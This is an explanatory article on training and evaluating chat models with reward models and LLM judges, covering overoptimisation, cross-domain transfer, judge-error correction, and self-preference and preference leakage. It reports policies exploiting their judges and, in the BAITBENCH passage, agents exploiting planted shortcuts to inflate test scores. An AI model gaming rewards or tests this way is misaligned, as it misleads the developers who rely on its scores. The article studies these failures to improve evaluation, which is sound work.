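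Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed averaging reward models as a remedy for policies that overfit a single one. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), later work found that such ensembles reduce the problem without removing it, partly because their members share errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on school mathematics with several evaluators had a smoother reward curve than one trained with a single evaluator, but its accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. It had found strategies that worked on all the evaluators. Adding a second model from the same family is therefore unlikely to help much.

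The remaining option is to retrain the judge on the policy's latest answers, so that they no longer lie outside its training data. Gao and colleagues' formula suggests how much this could help. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

β × d × ln k

Four stages would add about 1.4 × β × d. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances can be summed, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, later ran the process in a simulated setting and found that overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round. With some choices of starting policy for each round, however, the policy often failed to recover from exploiting an early judge.

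Singh and colleagues' experiments with newer answers showed that retraining needn't start from scratch. But the new labels have to come from a person or model that can detect the exploit. If Liu and colleagues had used gpt-oss-120b to label their final policy's answers, a new judge would have learned to overrate them too. People should therefore provide at least some of the labels, especially for answers whose scores have risen suddenly.

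## What a chat model learns when its training covers one domain

Even a reward that the policy never exploits usually covers only some of the requests users send. Many developers train on mathematics because a program can check the answers. This leaves open whether training on mathematics also improves a model's writing of, for example, apology notes, or the reverse.

Comparing released models rarely shows whether the prompts or the reward made one of them better at chat, because both usually differ. A mathematics run typically combines mathematics prompts with a verifier, while a chat run combines chat prompts with a reward model.

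### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two independently. Their main runs all started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model without post-training, and used PPO on 5,000 prompts. The prompts came from one of three sources:

- *mathematics*: competition problems
- *multi-domain*: questions with known answers, mostly in science and engineering, with some in business, economics and history
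- *chat*: open-ended requests with no reference answers

For the first two sources, the reward came from either a verifier or an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which was not given the known answer. For chat prompts, the reward always came from the reward model.

All figures in the table below are percentages. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition math problems, and HumanEval is a set of programming tasks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are chat tests in which an LLM judge compares the policy's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model.

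| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Multi-domain | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Multi-domain | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

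A policy trained on mathematics with a verifier scored 79.8% on MATH500, and one trained on chat with a reward model scored 79.2%, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics. The math-trained policy had a small lead on AIME, a harder competition, with 14.3% against 11.7%. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, it scored 29.9%, while the chat-trained policy scored 61.2%.

Changing both the prompts and the reward improved chat by more than the sum of the gains from changing each alone. Compared with training on mathematics with a verifier, changing only the reward added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, changing only the prompts to multi-domain ones added 5.2, and changing both added 17.9. Yin and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward matters mainly when good answers can differ in more than the final result. For example, a reward model has little basis for ranking two correct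 solutions to an algebra problem, but it can rank two explanations of a historical event by their clarity, detail and tone.

The earlier model General-Reasoner-4B scored lower on AlpacaEval 2, at 30.3%, even though its developers used a verifier and 46 times as many multi-domain prompts.

### Mixing domains and training in stages

Yin and colleagues also combined the two kinds of training, either by mixing the prompts in equal halves or by running one stage after the other:

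| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and chat mixed, reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mathematics and chat mixed, verifier for mathematics | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Multi-domain and chat mixed, verifier for multi-domain | 77.6 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
| Mathematics with verifier, then chat | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Multi-domain with verifier, then chat | 80.0 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
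| Chat, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat, then multi-domain with verifier | 79.6 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

The mixed runs kept the gains in mathematics and most of the gains in chat. Their AlpacaEval 2 scores may be lower because each run had only 2,500 chat prompts, not because mathematics interfered with chat. Training on 3,000 chat prompts alone gave 46.4%, about the same as the mixture with a verifier.

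Chat scores rose much more than math scores as the number of chat prompts increased. With 1,000 chat prompts, the policy scored 76.4% on MATH500 and 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2. With 5,000, its score was 2.8 points higher on MATH500 and 26.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2. The larger runs also had more updates, so part of the improvement may come from longer training.

The order of the stages had modest effects, although Yin and colleagues conclude that it decides which gain the policy keeps. Putting mathematics before chat rather than after it changed MATH500 by only 2.8 points and AlpacaEval 2 by 3.4, and left Arena-Hard the same. Repeating one of the mixed runs with a different random seed moved most scores by up to 2.1 points. The clearest loss came from adding a mathematics stage to the finished chat policy, which lowered AlpacaEval 2 from 61.2% to 52.2%. Adding a multi-domain stage instead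 lowered it by less than a point. The staged runs also had twice as much training as the mixed ones, so their higher MATH500 and Arena-Hard scores are not good evidence for training in stages.

### Does chat training teach mathematics?

The most surprising of these results is that training on chat prompts improved the model's mathematics. Some of this gain probably has little to do with mathematics. A model without post-training often rambles, repeats itself or fails to stop, and almost any reward for good answers will discourage this. Before training, 25.6% of the model's Arena-Hard answers ran into the length limit. After training with either kind of reward, about 1% to 3% did.

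Yin and colleagues argue that the policies reason better, because reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to about 20% and formatting errors were rare throughout. However, they counted endless repetition and similar breakdowns as reasoning errors, so their figures don't show whether the policies reasoned better or broke down less often.

MATH500 is also a doubtful test for Qwen models. *Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Given the first 60% of a problem, this model could reconstruct the rest for more than half of the test, which suggests that it had seen the problems before. Llama models gained little or got worse with random rewards, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also reports. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B, a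 larger relative of the policy that Yin and colleagues trained. Yin and colleagues ran no test with random rewards, so it is unclear how much of the 7.6-point gain from chat training depended on what the reward model preferred.

AIME 2026 is better evidence because the competition took place after the release of Qwen3. The chat policy also did better than the starting model on this test with one or a few attempts per problem. With 32 attempts, the starting model solved 36.7% of the problems at least once and the chat policy solved 26.7%. The difference is just three problems out of 30, but it fits the idea that training made existing solutions more reliable without adding many new ones.

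Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, ran a similar comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, after a short round of supervised fine-tuning. They used an earlier Skywork reward model for chat and a verifier for mathematics. One version of the policy answered directly, and the other wrote out its reasoning first:

| Training | MATH500, direct | AlpacaEval 2, direct | MATH500, reasoning | AlpacaEval 2, reasoning |
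|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 13.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 29.7 |
| Chat | 18.8 | 46.7 | 19.4 | 52.3 |
| Mathematics and chat mixed | 21.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 39.0 |
| Mathematics | 21.5 | 25.3 | 24.7 | 28.5 |

How much chat training improved mathematics performance depended heavily on the setup. Chat training gave the direct version about two-thirds of the gain that mathematics training did, but gave the reasoning version only a tenth. Mathematics training slightly lowered the AlpacaEval 2 scores of both versions.

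### Checks on the chat scores

Yin and colleagues' chat scores come from an LLM judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct. Because such judges have biases, the researchers had a second one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rescore three of the policies. The chat policy still came first, but its lead over the mathematics policy shrank from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard. The finding that the chat policy does best is therefore more reliable than the size of its lead.

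The chat policy also wrote longer answers, with a median of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval 2, compared with about 440 for the policies trained with a verifier. Adjusting the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting made little difference. After adjustment, the chat policy scored 77.0% and the mathematics policy 62.8%.

The contrast held for two other starting models:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 before training | Mathematics with verifier | Chat with reward model |
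|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 |

Unlike the two Qwen models, the Llama model had already been post-trained as an assistant, and the mathematics verifier added only 2.5 points to its chat score. Much of the Qwen models' improvement under a verifier therefore probably came from learning to answer requests properly, which an existing chat model can already do. All three models are small by current standards, and none could reason at length before answering in these runs.

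The choice of reward model is a bigger limitation. Yin and colleagues tried two smaller ones, and the resulting chat policies scored about 54% on AlpacaEval 2, still far above any policy trained with a verifier. But both reward models belong to the same Skywork family and learned from the same preference data. Bhaskar and colleagues replaced their Skywork model with ArmoRM, which comes from a different family. Before training, the direct version of their Llama policy scored −10.6 on WildBench, a chat test with scores from −100 to 100. Training raised this to 33.2 with the Skywork model but only to −10.2 with ArmoRM. Training on chat prompts evidently helps little unless a good reward model scores the answers.

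There is little evidence from human raters. Bhaskar and colleagues ranked answers to 50 WildBench prompts without knowing which model wrote them, and they placed their chat-trained reasoning policy above the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 60% of the time. The comparison is too small to be conclusive, and it included no policy trained on mathematics alone.

### Verifier rewards and unseen domains

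Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about transfer. They compared 18 released models, each with the model it was built from, on 16 tests of mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On average, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.9 points in the domains it covered and lowered it by 3.2 points elsewhere. Twelve of the 18 models lost accuracy outside their training domains.

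These models differ in their data, algorithms and starting points. Some of the losses also look like formatting failures. On TabFact, where models judge whether a table supports a statement, one Skywork model's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 7.1%. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the scoring program probably couldn't read many of the model's answers.

Changes in answer format can also look like transfer. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models from before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Training had taught the models to put their final answer inside a box, where commonly used scoring programs look for it. Under that scoring, accuracy on multiple-choice questions in other subjects rose by an average of 22.5 points. When answers in ordinary text also counted, the gain was 4.0 points. For a 32-billion-parameter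 pair with a different training recipe, almost none of the gain was due to formatting.

Hu and colleagues' controlled experiment is stronger evidence than their survey of released models. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason and trained three copies of it with GRPO, using a verifier as the reward. Each copy trained on 40,000 problems from one domain. None of the three improved significantly outside its own domain. The mathematics copy improved on several coding tests but got worse at knowledge-heavy ones, with the largest drop in finance, from 52.0% to 44.7%. Its scores in law and fact-checking hardly changed. The copy trained on knowledge questions improved in mathematics but got worse at the knowledge tests, apparently because skill in one such subject does little for another.

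The gap between gains inside and outside the domain also grew with training on mathematics, from 2.1 points after 100 steps to 6.2 points after 1,200. Hu and colleagues describe the weak transfer as consistent across starting models, but when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, its average accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that training on mathematics can help with code. Most of the tests that Yin and colleagues count as checkable are in mathematics or code, where Hu and colleagues also saw transfer. The main exception is GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On that test, training on mathematics with a verifier left the 4-billion-parameter model at 43.4%, training on multi-domain questions with a verifier lowered it to 38.9%, and chat training raised it to 49.0%.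 These differences could be due to chance, but they give no sign that training with a verifier improves a model's knowledge. Hu and colleagues had no open-ended chat test and used no learned reward model in their controlled runs, so their results can't show what chat training would have done.

The starting points also differ. Qwen3-4B-Base had never learned to act as an assistant, so any reasonable training could improve it in many domains. The DeepSeek model had much less room for such easy gains. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, also started from a model without post-training, Qwen3-14B-Base, and found broad gains from training on mathematics alone. For example, accuracy on questions about a conversation rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. But accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as avoiding commas,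 rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%.

Their study also shows that the training method matters. Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions to the same kind of mathematics problems cut the IFEval score to about 42%. Reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities much less, probably because the policy learns from its own answers, which the starting model was already likely to produce. When training covers one domain, reinforcement learning may not improve other abilities, but it tends to damage them less than supervised fine-tuning does.

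### Abilities that need their own judge

Training a chat model on a narrow reward seems to improve the skills that the reward's domain shares with others. With almost any sensible reward, a new model learns to finish its answers and stay coherent. Step-by-step reasoning transfers between mathematics and code, and sometimes improves with chat training too. Specialist knowledge shows little sign of transferring. The quality of open-ended writing, such as an apology note, improves mainly when the model practises on open-ended requests and a good judge scores the results.

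Chat reward models also have gaps, most clearly in judging whether answers follow precise instructions. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an NVIDIA report, describes training an 8-billion-parameter model with a large scalar reward model on chat prompts, excluding those about mathematics and competitive programming. The trained model's Arena-Hard score rose from 71.7% to 89.9%, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, rose from 59.6% to 70.3%. Its score on IFEval, which tests precise instruction-following, fell from 66.3% to 45.5%. Bhaskar and colleagues saw a similar fall, from 50.5% to 36.8%, and attribute it to the reward model's inability to tell whether an answer follows such instructions.

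A program can check many of these instructions, but using it as the only reward made NVIDIA's model worse at chat, because badly written answers can pass too. NVIDIA therefore combined the program with the reward model:

reward = 1 + σ(z) if the answer passes the program's check, and 0 otherwise

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the reward model's score exceeds the group average. Suppose a user asks for an apology note without the letter u. A note that passes the check and has an average score gets a reward of 1.5, and one that scores a standard deviation higher gets 1.73. A note that contains a u gets 0, even if it is warmer. Training with this reward raised the IFEval score to 83.3%, while Arena-Hard fell by only 3.6 points, to 86.3%.

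NVIDIA put chat training first because it made answers shorter and less repetitive, which helped the later mathematics stage. The mathematics stage raised the AIME 2025 score from 72.3% to 80.2% but lowered the Arena-Hard score by another 2.3 points. The successor paper, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), reports that abilities still drifted as the number of stages grew. NVIDIA therefore saved the best checkpoint for each domain and distilled them into one model.

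For a general-purpose model, this evidence favours giving a large share of the training to varied chat prompts, with a strong reward model scoring the responses. Chat quality kept improving as more of these prompts were used, and it gained the least from training on other domains. Verifiers are still worth adding for difficult mathematics and precise instructions. Knowledge-heavy subjects need their own training data and tests, because a loss of ability in finance, for example, cannot be judged from mathematics or chat scores.

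## Using a judge to evaluate a chat model

After training a chat model on several domains, a developer needs to know how its answers changed in each one, for example whether its apology notes improved and whether its finance answers got worse. A judge can score thousands of answers, but the share it passes is only an estimate of the share that people would pass, and the error differs between domains. If people label a sample of answers in each domain, the developer can measure the error and correct for it.

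### The procedure

1. Turn the question into something people can label. "Is the model good at finance?" is too vague. "Would an adviser send this answer to a client unchanged?" has a yes or no for every answer.
2. Sample prompts separately for each domain, and record what share of real requests each domain makes up.
3. Have people label a random sample of the model's answers in each domain, without seeing the judge's verdicts or the model's name.
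4. Run the judge on the labelled answers and on a larger unlabelled set. If it compares pairs, run it in both orders. On the labelled answers, count how many of the good ones and how many of the bad ones it accepts.
5. Correct the judge's pass rate separately for each domain.
6. Report each domain's corrected score with its uncertainty, and only then an overall average weighted by the shares of real requests.

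### Correcting the score

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of a model's answers in writing and 70% in finance. On the labelled samples, it accepts 90% of the good answers in each domain, but it also accepts 20% of the bad answers in writing and 50% of the bad answers in finance.

The judge's pass rate, p, includes the good answers that it rightly accepts and the bad ones that it wrongly accepts:

p = θ × a + (1 − θ) × b

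Here θ is the true pass rate, a is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and b is the share of bad answers that it accepts. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p − b) / (a − b)

- writing: (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.71
- finance: (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.50

The model is therefore much better at writing than at finance, although the judge gave it the same score in both. Out of 100 finance answers, the judge accepts 45 of the 50 good ones and 25 of the 50 bad ones, which adds up to 70. A developer who used the average false-acceptance rate of 35% for both domains would estimate that 64% of the answers in each are good, which is too low for writing and far too high for finance.

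*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which comes from a 1978 article on estimating disease rates with imperfect screening tests. The formula also works for win rates, where θ is the share of comparisons in which people prefer the model's answer.

Real judges' error rates vary between domains at least as much as in the example. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large check a small Qwen model's reasoning on MMLU-Pro questions. The judge accepted 20% of the bad answers in engineering, 43% in mathematics, 61% in biology and 66% in law.

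The denominator, a − b, is called Youden's index, or J. It measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones, and it determines how much of a real improvement shows up in the raw score. In finance, J is 0.4, so if the true pass rate rises from 50% to 60%, the judge's pass rate rises by only four points.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The judge has the same error rates on the labelled answers as on the rest. The labelled set may contain a different proportion of good answers, but the error rates must not change with the answers' length or style, or with the model that wrote them.
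- The judge accepts good answers more often than bad ones. If J is close to zero, small errors in a and b cause huge errors in θ.
- The human labels are correct. If annotators disagree about which apology notes are warm enough, the developer needs a rule for settling disputes, such as a majority vote.
- Every answer is either good or bad. Grades from 1 to 5 require a table of how often the judge turns each true grade into each other grade, and many more labels to fill it in.

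Labels can also be wrong because of software bugs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a bug that recorded some contract clauses as compliant even though the reviewers' comments described violations. An automated system for improving prompts then deleted correct tax rules to match the faulty labels.

### How much a judge adds to human labels

The correction makes a score more accurate on average but less precise, because a and b are themselves estimates. With n judged answers, and m_good and m_bad labelled ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

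[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × a(1 − a)/m_good + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m_bad] / (a − b)²

Suppose the developer has 200 randomly chosen labelled answers in each domain and 1,000 more that only the judge has scored. The 95% margin of error is then about 8 points in writing and 16 in finance. Treating the judge's raw scores as exact would give a margin of about 3 points in both. Having the judge score more answers hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would reduce the finance margin only to 14 points.

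The 200 labels alone would give a smaller margin, about 6 points in writing and 7 in finance. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, the corrected score is more precise than the same number of human labels only if the judge is accurate enough. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time when the true pass rate is 50%, and more often when it is higher or lower. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

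Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = h + λ × (p − p_labelled)

Here h is the share of labelled answers that people passed, p_labelled is the share of the same answers that the judge passed, and p is the judge's pass rate on the larger set. λ is the weight that minimises the variance, and it approaches zero for a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose people pass 52% of the labelled finance answers, while the judge passes 73% of those answers and 70% of the larger set. The labelled sample was apparently slightly better than average, so with λ = 0.4 the estimate falls to 50.8%.

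| Method, with 200 labels per domain | Margin in writing | Margin in finance |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±8 points | ±16 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6 points | ±7 points |
| PPI++ | ±5 points | ±6 points |

In this example, using the judge with PPI++ is worth about 130 extra labels in writing and 40 in finance. For a single model with fresh, randomly chosen labels, PPI++ is the better choice. The advantage of the correction formula is that it can reuse labels from an earlier model, which saves a lot of work if the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

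Fiedler's results for law show how much correction can matter. Mistral Large passed 72.3% of the answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B, although only 33.4% were correct. With PPI++, the estimate was about 37%. The correction formula, using labels for the Qwen model's answers, gave 35%. Its interval ran from 0% to 65% because J on those answers was only about 0.18.

### Agreement lost outside the tuning subset

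Developers often use human labels to improve the judge's prompt as well as to measure its errors. If they use the same labels for both, the measured error rates will be too low.

Wahi tuned the prompt of a judge that rates code quality from 1 to 5. On the 15 code directories used for tuning, the judge's rating exactly matched the reference rating 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, it matched 51.9% of the time. If the 54 included those 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

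Part of the drop may be due to chance. Agreement on 12 of 15 directories is compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 96%, and picking the best of several prompts would make the figure even less reliable. The reference ratings also differed, because senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories and a model that Wahi had tuned to match the engineers rated the other 39. The result for the full set therefore mostly measures agreement with another model.

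On a set this small, it is hard to tell whether later changes to the judge improved it or only produced noise. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric left agreement between 42.6% and 46.3%, no better than the original prompt's 46.3%. Asking the judge for its reasons before the score, without changing the rubric, raised agreement to 51.9%. Wahi considers this the only reliable gain, but it means the judge got just three more directories right than it did with the original prompt.

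A developer should set aside some labelled answers in every domain before tuning begins and use them only once, to measure the final judge. If the result is disappointing and the developer tunes the judge again, the next measurement requires new labelled answers.

### Judges that favour their own answers

The judge used for evaluation should be independent of the judge used for training, because judges that share mistakes can score the same answers wrongly. They probably share mistakes if they learned from the same preference data, or if one learned from the other. Judges from the same model family have similar training data and may also favour answers written in their family's style.

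Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than they deserve. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. Even when a judge prefers its own wrong answer, it may be unable to tell which answer is right, since it got the question wrong itself.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation by re-running four earlier studies, including a well-known 2024 experiment by Panickssery and colleagues on news summaries. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse of two, replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse, and checked whether the judge chose the replacement as often as it had chosen its own.

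Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, which was how often a judge chose other models' inferior answers. On one set of news articles, for example, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary 49.2% of the time but chose other models' inferior summaries 17.8 points more often. Some judges still had a clear bias. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points above the control. Asking judges to reason first did not consistently help.

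Much of what looks like self-preference is therefore ordinary inaccuracy on difficult questions. Switching to a judge from another model family won't fix these errors, but you can find them by comparing the judge's verdicts with labels in each domain.

Holding the answer fixed and changing the judge makes self-preference easier to isolate. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank each judge gives its own medical answer with the rank other judges give it. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the other judges did, so counting wins would have missed the bias. Judges favoured other models from their own family by about the same amount. The comparison assumes that the other judges are a fair reference, which human rankings could confirm.

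Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result on a task designed to avoid the stylistic differences found in written answers. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source, but a judge gave a selection a higher score when a label described it as the judge's own, even if the label was false. The two results are compatible if judges respond both to labels and to familiar writing. A developer should hide the names, although the judge will still see the writing style.

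A detailed rubric doesn't eliminate self-preference either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias grew with answer length on a medical and a coding benchmark. On the coding benchmark, the self-preference ratio (1 means no bias) was 1.88 for outputs that judges recognised as their own.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model, called a student, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

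The *preference leakage score* measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as the judge. If a student wins 60% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 40% according to the other student's teacher, the average of the two win rates is 50%, and its own teacher's figure is 20% above that average. The score averages this excess over the two students in a pair.

For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the scores depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

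| Relationship between judge and training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote them | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from an older or newer series in the same family wrote them | 2.8% |

The effect doesn't appear with every pair of models. With the same kind of student, the score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Every pair with substantial leakage included Gemini, so the experiment gives little idea of how large the effect would be with today's models.

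The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the large models only labelled preference pairs for DPO instead of writing answers for the students to imitate. This is closer to how a training judge is used, but reinforcement learning exposes a policy to a judge's preferences for much longer. Mixing in human-written data reduced the leakage proportionally, but there was no safe threshold.

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, with accuracies between 30% and 53%. A small text classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable stylistic patterns from their teachers. Rewriting the answers to remove these patterns roughly halved the leakage between GPT and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%. Telling the judge to avoid the bias did not help.

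Developers often don't disclose which models wrote their training data, so an evaluator may not know which judges are related to the model being tested. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, even when the two aren't directly related. The practical response is to have a second, unrelated judge score the same answers.

### Re-judging with an unrelated family

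*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that raised the public test score without solving the task. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether each submitted solution had exploited the shortcut. Both judges came from model families that were also under test, so either could have judged agents from its own family more leniently.

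The researchers had GLM-5.2, which was unrelated to any of the agents, judge all 1,258 runs again. It classified 59.5% of them as reward hacking, compared with an average of 57.1% for the original judges. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of runs and with Claude on 93.5%.

The researchers also tested directly whether each judge was lenient toward its own model family. Claude and GPT had different standards, so the researchers first measured the gap between the two judges on agents from other families, then checked whether the gap changed on agents from each judge's own family. The changes were 0.8 and 2.5 percentage points. Both were compatible with zero, though only narrowly for GPT.

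Agreement was lower on one of the three tasks than the overall rate suggests. Claude and GPT agreed on about 97% of runs in the two tasks with a real pattern to learn, but on only 86% in the third, where the labels were random and the right response was to report that there was nothing to learn. Adjusted for chance, agreement on that task was only moderate.

Agreement between judges doesn't establish that they are right. Prasad and colleagues compared the judges with a small set of human labels. When Claude and GPT agreed, they matched the human label in only 18 of 23 cases. The match rate is probably higher in ordinary runs, because the researchers chose mostly difficult cases, but the result shows why a second judge can't replace a human-labelled sample.

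### Ranking models and judging single answers

A judge can be poor at assessing single answers and still rank models correctly. Suppose its values of a and b are the same for every model. The difference between two models' raw pass rates is then

difference in raw pass rates = J × difference in true pass rates

A judge with a J of 0.15 shrinks a true lead of 10 points to 1.5, but the better model still scores higher if the test is large enough. The test would need roughly 44 times as many answers as with a perfect judge, because the number required grows with 1/J².

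Ranking fails when the judge makes different errors for different models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B, and Mistral Large's raw scores were wrong in different ways in each subject:

| Subject | Gemma: true | Gemma: judge | Qwen: true | Qwen: judge | Gemma's true lead | Lead according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.4% | 72.3% | 30.8% | 69.8% | +2.6 | +2.5 |
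| Mathematics | 73.8% | 77.6% | 73.5% | 82.2% | +0.3 | −4.6 |
| Biology | 76.6% | 69.9% | 71.8% | 82.6% | +4.8 | −12.7 |

In law, the judge was barely better than chance on single answers and roughly doubled both models' scores, but the two errors almost cancelled out, so the lead it measured was accurate. Fiedler attributes this to luck. In mathematics, the judge was much better at telling good answers from bad but put the wrong model ahead. In biology, it accepted 98.8% of Qwen's good answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's, so Gemma scored well below Qwen even though it was actually ahead.

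Reusing Qwen's labels to correct Gemma's score made the biology result worse. The correction formula put Gemma at 24.4% and 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded the true value. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, gave the right direction for the difference but overestimated its size at about 14 points. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing labels. A clear difference in J is a reason not to share them, but finding none doesn't guarantee a correct result, since the mathematics comparison passed this check and was still wrong.

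Benchmarks for judges tend to measure either accuracy on individual items or how well a judge's ranking of models matches people's, but not both. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several of the first kind and others, such as JuStRank, of the second. Frick and colleagues measured both, and one of their reward models did very well at ranking chat models but poorly on individual pairs.

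A ranking that is good overall can also hide a bias towards particular models. Li and colleagues note that Arena-Hard's ranking has a 96.7% correlation with the human ranking, yet leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini reached 28.7% on the same benchmark. On another leaderboard, AlpacaEval 2.0, with a GPT-4 model as the judge, three Vicuna models trained on GPT models' answers ranked an average of 1.3 places higher than in human voting. Three models provide only weak evidence, but a developer comparing two close competitors should take the possibility of bias seriously.

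Some developers also want the judge to explain what is wrong with an answer, which requires a further test. Tang and colleagues gave judges pairs of conversations in which one conversation had a single planted flaw. They counted a verdict as correct only if the judge picked the better conversation, found the turn with the flaw and named the type of flaw. Weaker judges tended to name the same type every time, so a developer who tallied the flaws they named would get a misleading picture of the chat model's faults.

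### When to replace the judge

Developers should use a program instead of a judge wherever a program can check the whole question, such as whether an apology note avoids the letter u or whether code passes its tests. If a program can check only part of the question, developers should report that part separately, so that the judge's errors about a note's tone, for example, don't affect the letter count.

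People should replace the judge in any domain where J is low. In the finance example, the judge was worth only 40 extra labels, and labelling 40 more answers may be easier than maintaining a judge. People should also make the final comparison when two models' corrected scores are too close to separate. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Chatbot Arena, the corrected win rates had intervals 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to decide between similar models.

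Domain experts are necessary when an answer can look good to a general reader and still be seriously wrong. Wahi describes a program that never released the memory it allocated and would eventually crash. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while an expert gave it 1. In another case, the judge described the error handling as defensive when the code silently discarded every error. That code also contained real passwords. In a contract review, the judge treated a stray semicolon as more important than an illegal three-year term.

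Ordinary annotators might miss the same faults as the judge, and their labels would then make the judge look accurate. For domains like these, experts should label the calibration sample, even if that means the developer can afford fewer labels and has to report a wider interval.
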